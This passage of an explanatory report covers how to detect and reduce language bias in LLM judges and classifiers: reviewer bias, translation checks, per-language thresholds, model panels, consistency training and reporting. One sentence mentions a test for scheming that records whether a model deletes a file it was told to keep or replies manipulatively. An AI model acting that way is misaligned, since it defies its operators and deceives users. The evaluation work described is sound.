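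Human reviewers have biases too. They may not know the dialect of a text, and local norms affect what they consider harmful. In the Singapore-led test, French and English reviewers saw similar advice on defeating copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought it was detailed enough to be usable. One person labelled all the Telugu answers. The Japanese reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. They never overruled the judge when it had marked an answer unacceptable. The Japanese team recommends hiding the verdicts in future.

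The engineer could have at least two bilingual people label the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. Some answers should appear in both languages, to show whether the reviewers apply a different standard in each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, recommends validating LLM judges separately in each language and reporting how often human raters disagree.

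A cheaper check is to translate the answers into one language and score them again. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) used this check in a study of whether a model writes differently to men and women. GPT-5 mini wrote messages in 16 languages, and GPT-4o judged their style. When the researchers translated the messages into English and had GPT-4o judge them again, the size of the gender gap typically changed by 2% to 14%, though by more in some languages, including Vietnamese.

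If a gap between languages remains after translation, the judge's weakness in one language is unlikely to be the whole cause. If the gap disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the translator may have removed a real difference. In the Singapore-led test, a request to "forge" handwriting became, in Malay, a request to "copy" it. A translation that softened an answer in the same way would make it look safer. The engineer could also translate English answers into Chinese to see how the judge scores the same content in its weaker language.

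Testers can also use a second judge, preferably from another company. Pauli and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B for English messages and arguments, and the two judges' patterns of gender differences had correlations of 0.85 and 0.81. If the judges disagree, the result depends on which one is used. They can also agree and both be wrong, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In the feedback test, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%.

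Tests with objective outcomes, such as whether a model finds planted flaws, avoid much of the problem. The model could give the line number of each flaw, and software could compare it with the known location, whatever the language of the prompt. However, a model may point to the right line for the wrong reason, so someone still has to read a sample of the explanations. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, and they cover only the kinds of mistake the engineer thought of. Many judgements have no objective outcome to check. In a test for scheming, software can record whether a model deleted a file it was told to keep, but not whether its reply was manipulative.

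## Can language bias be reduced once it is found?

An engineer who finds that a model misses more flaws in Chinese can have it do all its judging in one language, change how much evidence it needs before flagging a flaw in Chinese, or combine answers from several languages or models. A developer who controls the model can also train it to give the same answers in every language.

### One working language

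The engineer's tool could accept questions in any language, translate them into English before the model judges the case, and translate the explanation back. Every user then gets the verdict the model would give in English, except where translation changes the meaning.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three commercial services that classify requests to a voice assistant. Each service chooses among 59 purposes and gives its choice a probability. The application acts on the choice if the probability is at least 90%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. When asked for the time, GPT-6 Luna chose the right purpose in both English and Swahili, but gave it a probability of 98% in English and 52% in Swahili, so only the Swahili speaker would have had to wait for a person.

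The researchers sent 1,000 requests in 51 languages. When a service classified a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version was on average 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more likely to clear the threshold. Translating the requests into English before classifying them reduced this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Translation also makes verdicts more accurate on some tasks, but not on others. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a fixed classifier detected toxic text better after translation in 12 of 16 languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* found the opposite for four LLM judges that rated machine translations involving African languages. The judges' scores had correlations with human scores of 0.24 to 0.33 when the judges first translated the text into English, and 0.33 to 0.41 when they read the original under English instructions.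 A judge that translates a clumsy sentence can repair the mistakes it is supposed to notice.

The engineer could therefore leave the code and comments as they are and standardise only the language of the instruction. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that English grading instructions were sufficient, and often better, for material in other languages. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, translating the instructions raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave to the same texts by 0.32. Native speakers had checked only some of the translations, so poor wording may explain part of the difference.

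Translating prompts into a single working language doesn't remove the model's bias in that language. If the model misses 20% of flaws in English, it will miss the same flaws for Chinese speakers, plus any that a translation error hides. Translation also suits questions with one right answer better than requests for advice, where it may remove clues about the user's circumstances.

### A threshold for each language

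If the model needs more evidence to flag a file in Chinese than in English, the engineer can lower the threshold for Chinese. She needs a set of Chinese files labelled as flawed or unflawed, and a score for each file, such as the share of repeated runs that flag it. She sets the cut-off so that 10% of the unflawed files score above it, the same false-alarm rate as in English. She then checks what share of the flawed files score above the cut-off.

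Applied to the earlier invented example, this gives:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 10% |
| Chinese, slower to flag | 71% | 6% |
| The same, after lowering the cut-off | 80% | 10% |
| Chinese, less able | 71% | 17% |
| The same, after raising the cut-off | 59% | 10% |

Adjusting the model's threshold to match its English false-alarm rate corrects the bias if the language of the prompt has only shifted that threshold. If the language has made the model worse at detecting flaws, the adjustment makes it miss even more of them.

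Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, measured how much harm this does in practice. They trained a simple classifier to sort news articles in 16 languages used in Africa, including English, into seven topics, and wanted at most 10% of articles to receive a wrong automatic label. Using labelled articles, they chose a probability threshold that the correct topic reached at least 90% of the time. For a new article, the program keeps every topic that reaches this threshold. If exactly one remains, the program assigns it. Otherwise, a person decides.

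With one level for all languages, the correct topic remained after this step for 90% of articles overall but only 77.5% of Somali ones. With a separate level for each language, the figure was between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language. But the share of Somali articles that needed a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%, because the classifier was still poor at Somali.

About 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough, but the examples have to resemble the real material. In a second task, judging the mood of tweets, the researchers set the levels on one published dataset and tested them on another, and the rate for Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%. The classifier is far simpler than an LLM, but the method uses only its probabilities, so it works with any model that supplies them.

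Yao and colleagues found the same limit with their commercial services. They gave each language its own threshold, aiming for errors in 5% of the requests handled automatically. The share of requests that the services handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

### Combining answers from several languages

The engineer could also ask about each file in both English and Chinese and average the scores. The bias in each language has two parts:

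bias in a language = bias shared by all the languages + bias specific to that language

Averaging a model's scores across languages leaves the error they share unchanged and replaces the language-specific errors with their average. Suppose a flaw deserves a severity score of 60. If the model gives it 52 in English and 68 in Chinese, the average is 60, which is correct. If the scores are 52 and 44, the average is 48, which is better than the Chinese score but worse than the English one.

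Combining yes-or-no verdicts from two languages requires a rule for disagreements. In the earlier table of 200 flawed files, the model flagged 130 in both languages, 30 only in English and 12 only in Chinese. Flagging a file when either verdict is "yes" would catch 172 of them, or 86%. Requiring a "yes" in both languages would catch 65%. With false-alarm rates of 10% in English and 6% in Chinese, the first rule would wrongly flag between 10% and 16% of sound files, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

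According to the earlier threshold formula, English alone could also reach 86% with a lower threshold, at a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Adding Chinese is worthwhile only if the combined false-alarm rate is clearly below 15%. The engineer should also compare the English-Chinese pair with two English runs, which cost about the same and may catch some of the same extra flaws.

When a model answers a question in several languages, picking out the right answer is harder than producing one. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) found that using several languages made at least one right answer more likely. But when models judged which of their own answers was best, their choices were usually less accurate than the answers from the English-only methods.

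Taking the majority answer across languages is not reliable either. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on questions in 14 to 17 languages in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*. The answers selected for their support across languages were right only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

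### Combining different models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) provides the best evidence that mixing models reduces bias. Ten models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others, using three prompts and four rating scales, which made 120 judge designs for each task. A design's bias was the difference between its average score and that of human raters.

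They then averaged the scores of three designs at a time, each using a different model. Compared with the average single judge, these groups had 37.0% less bias for sentiment and 34.6% less for toxicity. When all three models used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%, so part of the benefit came from varying the prompt and scale. Adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and judges beyond the third made little difference.

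One would expect this pattern if some models rate too high and others too low. If the biases were independent and centred on zero, averaging k judges would divide the typical bias by √k, a reduction of 29% with two judges, 42% with three and 55% with five. The observed reductions with three judges are somewhat smaller, which suggests that the judges share some of their bias. The biases were small to begin with, averaging 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7.

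These results are compatible with the evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes, because the studies measure different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured each judge's overall lean, which an opposite lean in another judge can cancel. Kohli measured errors on particular items, which averaging can't correct if every judge gets the same item wrong.

The studies also use different points of comparison. In Kohli's main test, the majority vote barely beat the best judge but was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. Choosing only strong models for a panel may reduce the benefit, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors.

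Fu and Liu's *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) varied the language, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not, and its results are less encouraging. Three open models graded the same material in several languages, on five tasks and with two kinds of verdict. The models' majority vote was more consistent across languages than the most consistent single model in only two of the ten comparisons, and in one it was less consistent than any of the three.

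Another approach estimates how far each model's score in a language departs from what the other scores would predict, and then subtracts the difference. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, calculate it without human labels:

correction = score − model's average over languages − language's average over models + overall average

Suppose model A scores a set of answers 50 in English and 40 in Chinese, while model B scores them 40 and 50. The corrections are +5 and −5 for A and −5 and +5 for B, and subtracting them makes all four scores 45. But if both models score 10 points lower in Chinese, every correction is zero and the 10-point gap remains. Detecting a shift that all the models share requires human labels or another trusted standard.

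Mahmood and colleagues report that the correction raised a five-model panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. However, the corrections for each language sum to zero across the models, so subtracting them can't change the panel's average score. The gain must come from something else, possibly the treatment of ties, so it is weak evidence that the correction removes bias.

### Training a model to be consistent

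Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a training method called direct consistency optimization. It uses the same question in two languages and needs no correct answers. For each possible answer, it multiplies the model's original probabilities in the two languages, rescales the results to add up to 1, and trains the model towards them. (Developers can also give one language more influence than the other.)

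If a model flags a file with probability 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Chinese, the new probability in both languages is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

If the file is flawed, this greatly improves the judgement in Chinese and slightly worsens it in English. The method makes the judgements in the two languages agree, but it also makes an error they share larger. If the original probabilities for the same flawed file were 0.4 and 0.3, the result would be 0.22, lower than either.

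In practice, accuracy usually rose as well. Liu and colleagues trained models on exam questions in 14 languages and measured consistency by how similarly a model ranked the possible answers in different languages:

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6% → 79.2% | 72.5% → 76.5% | 58.1% → 67.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 80.1% | 70.1% → 71.0% | 62.3% → 64.8% |
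| Qwen3-14B | 76.1% → 78.8% | 76.6% → 77.0% | 67.3% → 68.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2% → 77.5% | 59.8% → 60.3% | 52.9% → 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% → 70.3% | 57.3% → 64.8% | 45.8% → 53.4% |

Qi and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, compared this method with three others and found that it raised consistency by 6 to 20 points, depending on the model and test. Training models towards the answers with the most support across languages also helped every time, but by less than 2.5 points. Training models to copy their own English answers worked well on some factual questions, but on the exam questions it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 11.3 points when English was paired with one other language at a time. In one test, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity without retraining it raised Aya's consistency by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, because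 the model chose the same option letter nearly every time.

The gains carried over poorly to other tasks. Models trained to complete factual statements hardly improved on the exam questions. Training on a different multiple-choice test raised consistency on the exam by 4 to 7 points, less than training on the exam itself. A developer who wants consistent code reviews would probably have to train the model on code reviews.

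Qi and colleagues also checked whether the training removed differences that people might want, such as different advice on tipping in English and Japanese. On multiple-choice questions about local facts, accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction. On open-ended questions about everyday life, direct consistency optimization lowered one model's accuracy outside English by 4.3 points, though most changes were below one point. The models in both studies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Only someone who can change the model itself can use this kind of training.

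### Retesting and reporting

A remedy that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, and some providers make updates hard to notice. Yao and colleagues point out that the name "gpt-6-luna" doesn't identify a particular version, while the other two services reported a dated version with every answer. The engineer should repeat the test after any announced update, and at regular intervals if the provider doesn't identify versions. The engineer should also retest after changing the translation program or rewording an instruction, and choose any threshold again when the model changes.

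A smaller gap after an update could be due to chance. Suppose the gap falls from 9 points to 4, and each figure has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the two tests used different files, the 5-point change has a standard error of √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Testing both versions on the same files usually gives a more precise estimate of the change. The files should stay private so they don't end up in the next model's training data.

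Anyone who relies on the results needs enough detail to judge them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* asks researchers to name the languages in which they did and did not validate an LLM judge, and to give a measure of uncertainty for each. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) recommends publishing, for each language and before release, how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, because thresholds checked only in English can fail elsewhere without any warning. For the code review, a report should include:

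| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Languages | The language of the instruction, comments, reasoning and answer in each condition |
| Items | The number of flawed and sound files, their source, and who checked the labels |
| Runs | The number per file and language, the model version, the dates and the settings |
| Prompts | The full text of every wording, and how the testers translated and checked it |
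| Refusals | The number of refusals and unreadable answers in each language, and how the testers counted them |
| Intervals | The hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the gap between languages, each with a 95% interval |

If the company has applied a remedy, the report should also give both rates in every language before and after the remedy, measured on files that the engineer did not use to choose or adjust it.
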